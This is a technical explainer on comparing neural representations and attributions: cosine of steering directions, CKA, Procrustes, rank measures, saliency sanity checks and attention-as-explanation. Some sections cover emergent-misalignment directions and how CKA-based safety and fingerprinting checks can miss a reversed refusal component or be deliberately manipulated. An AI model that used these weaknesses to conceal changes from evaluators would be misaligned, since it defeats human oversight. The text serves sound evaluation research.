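A high cosine between two directions guarantees similar effects only if the model isn't much more sensitive to the part that differs than to the part they share. For example, directions with a cosine of 0.8 are about 37 degrees apart. If one is the unit vector *a*, the other is 0.8*a* + 0.6*u*, where *u* is a unit vector perpendicular to *a*. Suppose each unit of *a* raises some behaviour by 3 points and each unit of *u* lowers it by 4. Adding the second direction then changes the behaviour by 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 points, compared with 3 for *a*.

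Steering experiments also give mixed evidence on whether vectors with high cosine similarity have similar effects. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built vectors meant to make models acknowledge hints in their written reasoning. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three of four hint types had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, and vectors for one type generally worked on others. But a vector built from the BBH reasoning benchmark also worked on other datasets, though it had low cosines with their vectors. The cosines may be low because the BBH vector came from an early layer. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned, but steering had little effect on most datasets.

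### Is there a shared misalignment direction?

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used differences of means to extract a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues report that most of the cosines between these directions were above 0.8. Soligo's team took this as evidence that different datasets lead to a common representation of misalignment.

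Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of datasets. One contained unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote two of the conversational datasets as coding tasks with the same content. The table gives the average cosine across layers.

| Model | Training datasets compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | +0.77 |
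| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | +0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | +0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Soligo's finding holds for datasets in a similar conversational format, but not for all datasets that cause misalignment. Format seems to matter more than subject, since medical advice was closer to opinions about music and art than to the same advice written as code. Some of the high cosines may therefore reflect a shared way of asking and answering questions, as the emotion directions reflected shared voices.

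A weaker training effect could also lower the cosines, because its direction is harder to estimate precisely. Rewriting the datasets in another format reduced misalignment by about half on average. Split-half cosines for each direction would show how much of the drop to 0.46 comes from this imprecision.

Li and colleagues then tested the effects of the directions by ablating them. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned but coherent answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

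This rules out the insecure-code direction as a general switch for misalignment, since removing such a switch should have lowered the rate. It doesn't show that the two kinds of training work through independent mechanisms, because ablating the insecure-code direction more than tripled the medical model's misalignment even though the directions were almost perpendicular. The insecure-code direction may have carried something that held misalignment back, or removing it may have disrupted the model in a less specific way. Ablating random directions in the same model would help tell these explanations apart.

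## CKA and other comparisons of whole representations

Separately trained networks don't share coordinates, so cosines between concept directions can't be used to compare them. Researchers instead compare how each network arranges the same inputs, most often with centered kernel alignment (CKA). A single unusual input can bring CKA close to 0, and CKA can stay at exactly 1 after a change that reverses a network's behaviour.

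### Why coordinates don't match

Swapping two neurons, along with their weights, doesn't change what a network computes, and a layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings.

Reordering the neurons would often not be enough to match two networks, because a feature that occupies one neuron in one network may be spread over many in another. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier search for groups of neurons in two networks where each group's activity could be reproduced by weighted sums of the other's. In the intermediate layers, the matching groups were very small.

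We can compare two networks even if their neurons differ in order or number, by looking at how each one arranges the same inputs. If both place "cat" near "dog" and far from "truck", the distances or dot products within each network will show it.

### Computing linear CKA

Suppose two networks process the same four words. The layer of interest has two neurons in network A and one in network B.

| Word | A | B | A, centered | B, centered |
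|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (5, 2) | 4 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| dog | (5, 0) | 4 | (2, −1) | 1 |
| car | (1, 2) | 2 | (−2, 1) | −1 |
| truck | (1, 0) | 2 | (−2, −1) | −1 |

1. Subtract each neuron's average over the four words, which gives the centered columns.
2. Within each network, take the dot product of every pair of words. In A, "cat" has dot products of 5, 3, −3 and −5 with the four words. In B, they are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Each network now has a 4 × 4 table.
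3. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables and add up the results. The "cat" row gives 5 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 16, and so does each of the other rows, so the total is 64.
4. Divide by the size of each table, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sizes are 16.49 and 4, so CKA is 64/(16.49 × 4) = 0.97.

If X and Y are the centered representations, the whole calculation is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

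where ‖·‖ is the size of a matrix as defined in step 4. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity of two tables of dot products. Other versions replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, or kernel, but Kornblith and colleagues found that this made little difference in most of their experiments. "CKA" usually means the linear version.

The result of 0.97 is very high for two networks that differ in an obvious way. Network A distinguishes "cat" from "dog", while network B gives them identical activations.

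### Other ways to compare representations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of one network's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds more pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares.

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the Euclidean distance that remains. It is a metric in the mathematical sense, so it is better suited than CKA to grouping models.

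Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, tabulates the distances between each network's representations of the inputs and correlates the two tables, often by rank. Mutual nearest neighbours is more local. It computes the share of each input's *k* nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common, then averages this share over the inputs.

Reordering the neurons doesn't change any of these measures. The table lists the other transformations that leave them unchanged, based on the survey by Klabunde and colleagues. The entries for RSA and nearest neighbours apply when those measures use Euclidean distances.

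| Measure | Transformations it ignores | Other differences it misses |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map, and shifts | How much variance each feature has |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | Most changes to low-variance features |
| Procrustes | Rotation; also scaling and shifts if both representations are first centered and scaled | Few, as it counts whatever rotation cannot remove |
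| RSA | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | The sizes of distances, if it compares ranks |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | Everything beyond each input's nearest *k* |

### Why CKA replaced CCA

Before 2019, researchers mostly compared networks with CCA and its variants. SVCCA discards the directions with the least variance before applying CCA, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the representation.

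Kornblith and colleagues objected that CCA scores don't change when any invertible linear map is applied to the activations, which causes the problem with small test sets described earlier. They also argued that the variance of a feature is informative. Networks trained from different random weights develop similar principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, but CCA gives these no more weight than the directions in which activations vary least.

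CKA does weight them. Let uᵢ be the pattern of scores that the inputs receive on the first network's *i*th principal component, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be proportional to the variance of that component. With vⱼ and μⱼ for the second network,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² √Σⱼμⱼ²).

The version of CCA that averages squared correlations uses the same overlaps, (uᵢ·vⱼ)², but without the variances.

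To compare the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another. With a good measure, this should be the layer in the same position, which random guessing would find roughly one time in ten.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
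| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, better version | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

This is strong evidence for CKA on that network, but the advantage didn't carry over to transformers, where all the measures passed the test and a version of CCA was among the best. The test also only requires the right layer to score higher than the others, so it is little help in interpreting a CKA of 0.8 by itself. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt note in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that the common measures often disagree even about whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

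CKA did identify a real problem in another experiment. When Kornblith and colleagues made a classifier eight times as deep, CKA showed that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. They also trained simple classifiers on each layer and found that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the extra layers contributed little.

### One distant point

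Take 100 points spread evenly in 10 dimensions, make an exact copy, and move one point in the copy very far away. The other 99 points stay where they were, but CKA falls almost to zero. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived a general formula for such cases. For a typical point among *n* points in *p* dimensions, it gives

CKA → √p/(n − 1) = √10/99 ≈ 0.03,

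which is close to √p/n.

The moved point's dot product with itself grows with the square of its distance, so it eventually outweighs the rest of the copy's table. CKA then depends only on how large that point's entry was in the original table, where the point was one of a hundred.

CKA also falls when the distance is finite. If the point moves at right angles to its original position by about three times a typical point's distance from the centre, CKA is 0.88. It falls to 0.31 at ten times the typical distance and 0.035 at a hundred times.

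The other measures give very different scores for the same two sets of points when the moved point is extremely far away:

| Measure | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.98 |
| RSA with rank correlation | 0.96 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 0.90 |
| Procrustes, as a cosine after scaling | 0.10 |
| Linear CKA | 0.03 |

Davari and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance as an addition to CKA because it is easy to interpret, but it offers little protection against outliers.

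Moving a point doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weights map the direction of the move to zero. Otherwise, the output may change greatly, but only for that one input.

In language models, the massive activations described earlier could be outliers like this. If a representation includes the first tokens that carry them, they could determine its CKA with another model, so it is worth computing the score with and without those tokens.

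CKA can also fall because of harmless changes that affect every input. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong, irrelevant noise across many neurons limits CKA to about √(k/P), where *k* is the number of dimensions in the original representation and *P* is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.1, even though the noisy representation still contains the original.

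Differences in scale can have the same effect. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives an example in which two closely aligned representations have a CKA of 2*M*/(*M*² + 1), which approaches zero as *M* grows. The same formula applies when two networks represent the same two uncorrelated features, but the first feature has *M* times the variance of the second in one network and the reverse is true in the other. For *M* = 100, CKA is 0.02.

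### Training a network to have a chosen CKA

Davari and colleagues also showed that CKA can be very low for representations that are equally useful to a classifier. They took a trained network's activations for 10,000 images and moved some of them without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations dropped to nearly 0, though a linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90% accuracy.

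Researchers often draw a heatmap of the CKA between every pair of layers in a network. Davari and colleagues trained a small image classifier to keep its original outputs while making its heatmap match a picture they had chosen, such as a Christmas tree, a carrot or a sword. The heatmaps closely resembled the pictures, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. Davari and colleagues could also make all the layers look alike under CKA, or all look different, while lowering accuracy by about half a percentage point.

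In the network trained to make its layers look alike, the representations of some images from a single class had moved far away from the rest. Training had therefore exploited the weakness described by the formula without being explicitly set up to do so.

These were deliberate manipulations, and Davari and colleagues say such changes may not arise in many applications. They advise particular caution when the training procedure is unknown, as with many models that people download.

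### Small components that control behaviour

The opposite error is more likely in a safety evaluation. CKA can stay high even though something important has changed. Suppose the largest component of a layer's activations represents a text's topic, while a smaller, uncorrelated component determines whether the model refuses a request. If the topic component has ten times the variance of the refusal component, replacing the refusal component with unrelated noise of the same variance leaves CKA at 1/(1 + 0.1²) = 0.99. At a hundred times the variance, CKA is 0.9999.

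Procrustes is more sensitive to such changes. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains that CKA squares the contribution of each component, which gives large components even more weight. In the two cases above, Procrustes gives cosines of 0.91 and 0.99.

CKA can stay at exactly 1 while a model's behaviour reverses. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever one coordinate is positive, and fine-tuning flips that coordinate's sign without changing the later layers. The model now answers the requests it used to refuse, and vice versa. But flipping the sign is a reflection, and reflections change neither CKA nor Procrustes distance. A model and its fine-tuned copy nearly share coordinates, so it is better to compare their activations directly as well.

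There is evidence of this error in real networks. Davari and colleagues compared an image classifier with an untrained network and with one trained on random labels. The early layers had fairly high CKA scores, though they detected very different features. In the LLaVA result described earlier, unlearning greatly changed the model's behaviour but CKA stayed high. The cause may be similar, if the unlearning changed a component with little variance.

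Stitching tests more directly whether one network's later layers can use another's representation, but it can also overstate similarity. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, note that it can succeed between networks that rely on different visual cues. They instead train the connector between the networks on artificial images that the first network represents almost exactly as it represents real ones. If the second network processes these images quite differently, the connector performs worse on ordinary images. By this stricter test, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks were less similar to ordinary networks than earlier studies had suggested.

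### The block structure in large networks

Sensitivity to a few inputs also complicates a well-known finding. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) computed the CKA between all pairs of layers in image classifiers of different sizes. In very wide or deep networks, a long run of consecutive layers had almost identical representations. These layers appeared as a bright square in the heatmap of CKA values, which they called the block structure. It also appeared in smaller networks trained on less data.

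In these layers, the first principal component accounted for most of the variance. CKA then reduces to the squared cosine between the two layers' first components, and removing that component almost eliminated the block. But the blocks in two networks trained from different random weights were not similar to each other.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) explained this two years later in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*. They found that a small group of images had scores on the first component that were orders of magnitude larger than the median. These images all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another of the same design. Leaving out the 10% of images with the largest scores removed the block in all three networks they examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

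The high CKA therefore mostly reflected how the layers treated a few images with a certain background, and wasn't evidence that they treated all images alike. The block wasn't meaningless, however. Plain blue images strongly activated the first network's layers, which confirmed that the network responded to the colour. The 2020 study had also found that some layers in a block could be removed with little loss of accuracy.

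### Thresholds and fingerprints in safety research

Recent safety studies use CKA to test whether a model has changed. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examines how system prompts, the standing instructions given to a chatbot, affect a model's layers. It counts a layer as changed if the average CKA between the layer's representations with and without the prompt is below 0.95.

A CKA threshold of 0.95 can miss considerable changes. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that if a table of dot products changes by a fraction ε of its size, CKA falls by at most 2ε², so a 5% change lowers it by no more than 0.005. Because CKA is a cosine, the smallest change that could bring it down to 0.95 is √(1 − 0.95²), or 31% of the table's size. A layer below the threshold has therefore changed considerably, but one above it may have changed too, particularly in a low-variance component.

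*AttnDiff* uses CKA to identify language models that derive from one another. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) uses CKA to compare image classifiers when estimating whether an attack designed for one would work on another, and cites CKA's robustness as the reason. Davari's results are a reason for caution in both settings. Someone who has copied a model has a motive to lower its CKA with the original, and the experiments on small image classifiers suggest that this may be possible without reducing accuracy much.

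### POUR's case for using CKA to evaluate unlearning

In *POUR*, Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit argument for CKA in this area. They want to make an image classifier forget one class, and their ideal is a model retrained from scratch without that class. Retraining starts from new random weights, so even a perfectly unlearned model would not share the retrained model's coordinates. They argue that CKA suits this comparison because it ignores rotation and uniform scaling, changes little under mild stretching, and depends only on the similarities between pairs of inputs.

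The Representation Unlearning Score is the harmonic mean of two numbers. The first is the CKA between the unlearned model and a reference model on the classes to be kept. The second measures forgetting. If the reference is the retrained model, forgetting is the CKA with that model on the forgotten class. When developers have no retrained model, as is often the case, the reference is the original model and forgetting is 1 minus the CKA with it on the forgotten class.

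The two versions of the score give very different impressions on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. POUR-D is Le and colleagues' method for changing the network's representations.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | Score using original | Score using retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0% | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned on kept classes | 0.0% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
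| POUR-D | 0.4% | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Gradient ascent | 15.4% | 0.79 | 0.29 |

When the original model is the reference, POUR-D scores as well as the retrained model. But when the retrained model is the reference, POUR-D scores only slightly higher than the original, which has forgotten nothing. On CIFAR-100, the original even scores higher than POUR-D (0.68 against 0.65), although it still recognises 92% of images in the class to be forgotten and POUR-D recognises only 1%.

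The version that uses the original model gives a better score to any difference from it on the forgotten class, whether or not the difference comes from forgetting. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on that class, lowered the CKA with the original to 0.21, below the retrained model's 0.26, even though the classifier could still recognise some of the images.

Two representations have a CKA of exactly 1 if and only if they differ only by rotation, reflection, uniform scaling or a shift on the inputs tested. A linear probe could then extract the same information from both. A CKA of 0.95 doesn't guarantee this, because the missing 0.05 could include the component that matters.

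The invariances also don't ensure that CKA is unaffected by the randomness of training. Nguyen's networks with blue and white backgrounds differed only in their random starting weights, but their blocks were dissimilar under CKA. In Le and colleagues' own experiments, the original and retrained models had a CKA of 0.98 on the kept classes of CIFAR-10, so the assumption seems reasonable there, but the CKA was only 0.78 on CIFAR-100.

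A low CKA on the forgotten class is even harder to interpret. Centering removes the class average, so CKA compares only how the images in that class differ from one another. Trained classifiers tend to map images of a class close to a single point, as POUR's theory assumes, which leaves little variation to compare. Two networks that both recognise the class well could therefore have a low CKA on it.

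Comparing two separately trained models that both learned the class would show how low a score to expect without any forgetting. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when neurons greatly outnumber inputs, so researchers also need a null baseline. They can test for forgetting more directly by training a probe to recognise the class and checking how quickly the model relearns it with further training.

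## Rank-based comparison of attributions

Each score in an attribution belongs to a known pixel, word or component, so researchers can compare two attributions entry by entry, without the alignment problems that led them to CKA. But the scores are often on unrelated scales. Attention weights, which show how much a model draws on each word, add up to 1. A gradient is the change in a logit per unit of input, and it can be negative. The scores from integrated gradients, another common method, add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and a blank one.

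Researchers often compare only the order of the attribution scores. The order stays the same if we double every score, or square scores that are all positive. But it doesn't reflect how large the scores are, so a reshuffling of negligible features can count as much as a change in the main causes.

### Four rank measures

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. With *n* entries and no ties,

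ρ = 1 − 6Σᵢdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between entry *i*'s two ranks. Kendall's tau counts pairs of entries instead. If *C* pairs have the same order in both lists and *D* pairs have opposite orders,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Both measures run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and both average 0 for unrelated lists.

Top-k overlap is the share of the *k* highest entries that two lists have in common. For unrelated lists it averages k/n. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) combines the overlaps O(d) at every depth *d*, with less weight on greater depths:

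RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ O(d).

The constant *p* lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller *p* puts more weight on the top of the list.

### Noise and real changes with the same score

Suppose a method scores six components of a model 5, 4, 3, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The first three account for more than 99% of the total. If a second run reverses the order of the last three, the difference is probably noise, but if it reverses the order of the first three, the main cause has dropped to third place.

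Either reversal moves two entries by two places each, so Σdᵢ² = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. Either one also reverses the order of 3 of the 15 pairs, so τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

| Measure | Last three reversed | First three reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top-1 overlap | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
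| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The RBO values are calculated as if the lists were identical after the sixth entry. Top-1 overlap separates the two cases most sharply, but it ignores everything below first place. RBO also separates them and uses the whole list, but neither measure uses the sizes of the scores. If the first three scores were 5.00, 4.99 and 4.98, reversing their order would also be noise, but RBO would still be 0.38.

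Cosine similarity can err in the opposite direction because, as with uncentered activations, scores that are all positive have a high cosine even when they are unrelated. If two unrelated lists of scores have the same average and a standard deviation equal to 20% of that average, their expected cosine is about 1/(1 + 0.2²) = 0.96. Subtracting each list's average first removes this effect and makes the cosine equal to the ordinary correlation between the scores.

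*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) compared attributions from medical image classifiers before and after quantization to 8 bits. Each attribution divides a total of 1 among the patches of an image. Because this makes every score positive, the average cosine similarity of 0.99996 is weak evidence of agreement by itself. The average rank correlation of 0.994 and the 97% overlap among the top 10% of patches are stronger evidence.

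Researchers often take the absolute values of attributions before comparing them, to rank features by strength, but this hides changes of sign. Reversing every sign turns all the evidence for an answer into evidence against it, yet rho, tau and cosine, which are −1 when computed on the signed values, are all 1 when computed on the absolute values.

### Saliency maps from random networks

A 2018 dispute over saliency maps, which are attributions with one score per pixel, centred on absolute values. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that networks with random weights produced much the same maps as trained ones. If so, the maps could not be explaining anything the networks had learned.

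Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced this result to two choices in the analysis, using a black image as the blank input and taking the absolute values of the scores. They examined integrated gradients on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. With a black blank input, the method always gives black pixels a score of zero, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. When the scores are absolute values, all these pixels tie for last place in both maps, whatever the weights are.

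If a fraction *f* of the pixels are zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated, Spearman's rho is approximately

3f / (3f + (1 − f)²).

That is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are, so a correlation close to 1 was almost guaranteed.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Some correlation remained because integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by each pixel's brightness, which is the same in both maps. Random numbers multiplied by brightness gave 0.42, so they would expect about 0.4 from maps that share only the brightness. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included, because the zeros then rank between the positive and negative scores and no longer inflate the correlation.

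Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, answered these objections with a larger study that reported Spearman's rho for both signed attributions and their absolute values. They randomized the weights of image classifiers from the output layer down, and also trained networks on shuffled labels. For natural images, they added two image-comparison scores, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

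Plain gradients changed as the weights were randomized. Integrated gradients, and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input, stayed highly correlated with the original attributions in absolute value, but their signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Whether these two methods pass the test therefore depends on whether the comparison includes signs.

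Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed. Taking absolute values can't explain this failure, because the method's SSIM also stayed high, and Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM with the signs kept. But SSIM also stayed high for GradCAM, which they judged to have passed.

Adebayo and colleagues checked that random maps scored close to 0 on their measures. That baseline is too low for methods that multiply by the input, because random numbers multiplied by the input score 0.42.

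### The choice of task and the reward for noise

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the images could explain guided backpropagation's failure. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so a good method might highlight the digit for both a trained network and a random one, giving similar maps.

They built tasks in which the two networks should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and neither map looked like the random network's. The method also worked on pairs of photographs where only one photograph determined the label.

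These results show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, so the results don't show how strong that dependence is. They also don't establish that the dependence holds on ordinary images.

The similarity measure creates a separate problem, because a method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would pass with an excellent score. The expected Spearman's rho between its attributions before and after randomization would be 0. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that no method can beat such noise on Spearman's rho as long as the true correlation isn't negative, and they proved similar results for SSIM and squared error. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of the good score that plain gradients get.

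Binder and colleagues then ranked the methods by a different test, blurring the 30 image regions that each method scored highest and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. Across 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than both in the randomization test. Blurring produces unnatural images, as they acknowledge, so this test is imperfect too.

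They also showed that randomizing a layer may change a network less than expected. In ResNet-34, an image classifier with connections that skip over layers, the scores for 1,000 classes remained correlated with the originals after one layer was randomized, so a faithful attribution map should also stay similar.

Binder and colleagues conclude that randomization can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that respond. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also treats the test as necessary but not sufficient. Practice has only partly changed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder's criticism, but still uses Spearman's rho on absolute values, which has the same problem with noise and also hides sign changes.

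### Attention as an explanation

A similar dispute concerned language models' attention weights, which researchers often displayed as heatmaps and read as explanations. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this reading on small recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and combine the results using attention.

"Attention is not Explanation" first uses Kendall's tau to compare attention weights with two other attributions, one based on gradients and the other on the change in output when a word is left out. For IMDb film reviews, tau was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leaving words out. For newsgroup posts, it was between 0.05 and 0.14. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, tau with gradients was at least 0.65 on every classification task.

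In long texts, tau depends heavily on how the unimportant words are ranked. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which form 15,931 pairs. Suppose only ten tokens matter, and attention and gradients both rank those ten highest, in the same order, but order the other 169 at random. About 89% of the pairs contain only unimportant tokens, so tau would be about 0.11. The observed 0.37 is therefore weak evidence of whether the two methods agree on the words that matter.

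Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may lower tau, but argue that this noise should also affect the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was more than 0.2 higher on average. This is a reasonable argument that noise isn't the whole explanation, but it assumes that attention ranks irrelevant words no more randomly than the other methods do. They also concede that attention may agree with the other methods on the top few words, which top-k overlap or RBO would have tested directly.

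The correlation also depends on whether importance is measured for the input words or for the network's internal vectors. A recurrent network attends to these vectors, which mix information from neighbouring words, rather than to the words themselves. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) used the same tau and found that attention correlated more strongly with the importance of the vectors than with that of the input words.

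Jain and Wallace's second argument used JS divergence instead of ranks. For each text, they searched for attention weights that were as far as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 in total variation, or 0.05 for question answering. The divergence often came close to its maximum of 0.69. In one negative film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the prediction the same. They concluded that a heatmap highlighting "waste" could not be the reason for the prediction.

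Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the tau results convincing but rejected this second experiment. The search had chosen new weights separately for every text, without asking whether any trained network would produce them. They kept the same two distance measures and changed the design:

- They fixed attention to be equal for every word. On the two news datasets, performance fell by less than 0.01, so attention had little to explain there.
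- They trained eight networks from different random starting weights to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes in a set of medical records, it already varied widely.
- They trained a whole network to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention. On IMDb it reached a JS of 0.41 with a total variation of 0.014, so alternatives do exist, but at the same cost in total variation they were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

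Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of attention weights to a simple network that processed each word without its neighbours. On IMDb, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. Results were similar on short film-review sentences, but on records of patients with anaemia the alternative weights worked as well as the originals. In most cases, then, the alternative weights had lost useful information about the words. JS could not have detected this loss, because it measures only how far the weights moved. As *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out, a high JS doesn't show whether the new weights are a misleading explanation or a second valid one.

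The claim that attention disagrees with other attributions is based largely on Kendall's tau. Whether very different attention could have produced the same prediction is a separate claim, which depends on how the search for that alternative attention was designed.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) removed one sentence at a time from yes-or-no questions and their accompanying passages, and measured the change in the log-odds of the answer. Average attention to each sentence was very similar across five open language models, with a median R² of 0.90 between pairs. But one model's attention explained only about 0.5% of the variation in another model's response to the removals.

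This supports Jain and Wallace without relying on ranks, but a mismatch in signs may have lowered the correlation. Attention is never negative, while the effect of removing a sentence can be positive or negative, depending on whether it pushes the answer towards yes or no. Attention could therefore track the size of these effects perfectly and still have a correlation near zero with the signed effects.

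### When explanation methods disagree

Attention is only one of many methods that can give conflicting accounts of the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) drew on interviews with practitioners to define six measures of agreement. Two use every feature: rank correlation, and the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order. The other four use only the top *k* features:

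- feature agreement, which is top-k overlap
- rank agreement, the share of features in both lists at the same rank
- sign agreement, the share in both lists with the same sign
- signed rank agreement, which requires the same rank and the same sign

In the six-entry example with k = 3, reversing the order of the first three scores leaves feature agreement and sign agreement at 1 but lowers rank agreement and signed rank agreement to 1/3. If features are ranked by absolute value, reversing every sign leaves feature agreement and rank agreement at 1 but lowers sign agreement and signed rank agreement to 0. Reporting all four measures would distinguish these two changes, although none of the measures uses the sizes of the scores except to rank the features.

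High agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Two methods that traced edges would agree very well but reveal nothing about the network.

Low agreement between two attribution methods doesn't show that either is wrong. Suppose a model's output equals a feature's value up to 1, then stays flat. If the feature is 3, its gradient is 0, but removing it lowers the output by 1. Both scores are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change and removal measures the effect of setting the feature to 0. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods a goal of training. This calls for caution, because agreement could rise without either explanation becoming more accurate.

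### Recent comparisons in language models

Researchers now compare attributions between models as well as between methods, partly because many commercial models can only be studied from outside. Chlenski and colleagues tested whether open models could stand in for closed ones, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Models often gave the same answer for different reasons. On the yes-or-no questions, the median R² between pairs of models was 0.72 for their answers but only 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences.

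Part of that gap comes from pooling the questions. The answers of two models that are usually right will correlate well simply because both models separate the "yes" questions from the "no" questions. When Chlenski and colleagues considered only questions that both models answered correctly, the attributions agreed more closely than the answers did.

Attributions can also score training documents to show which ones influenced an output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve such methods on language models with up to eight billion parameters, using Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and RBO. Methods based on different kinds of information, such as gradients and shared vocabulary, agreed poorly.

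Even some closely related methods had almost no rank correlation. Yet when Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two documents the other would rank higher, the predictions were often right. They conclude that a low average rank correlation doesn't rule out replacing one method with another that takes less compute.

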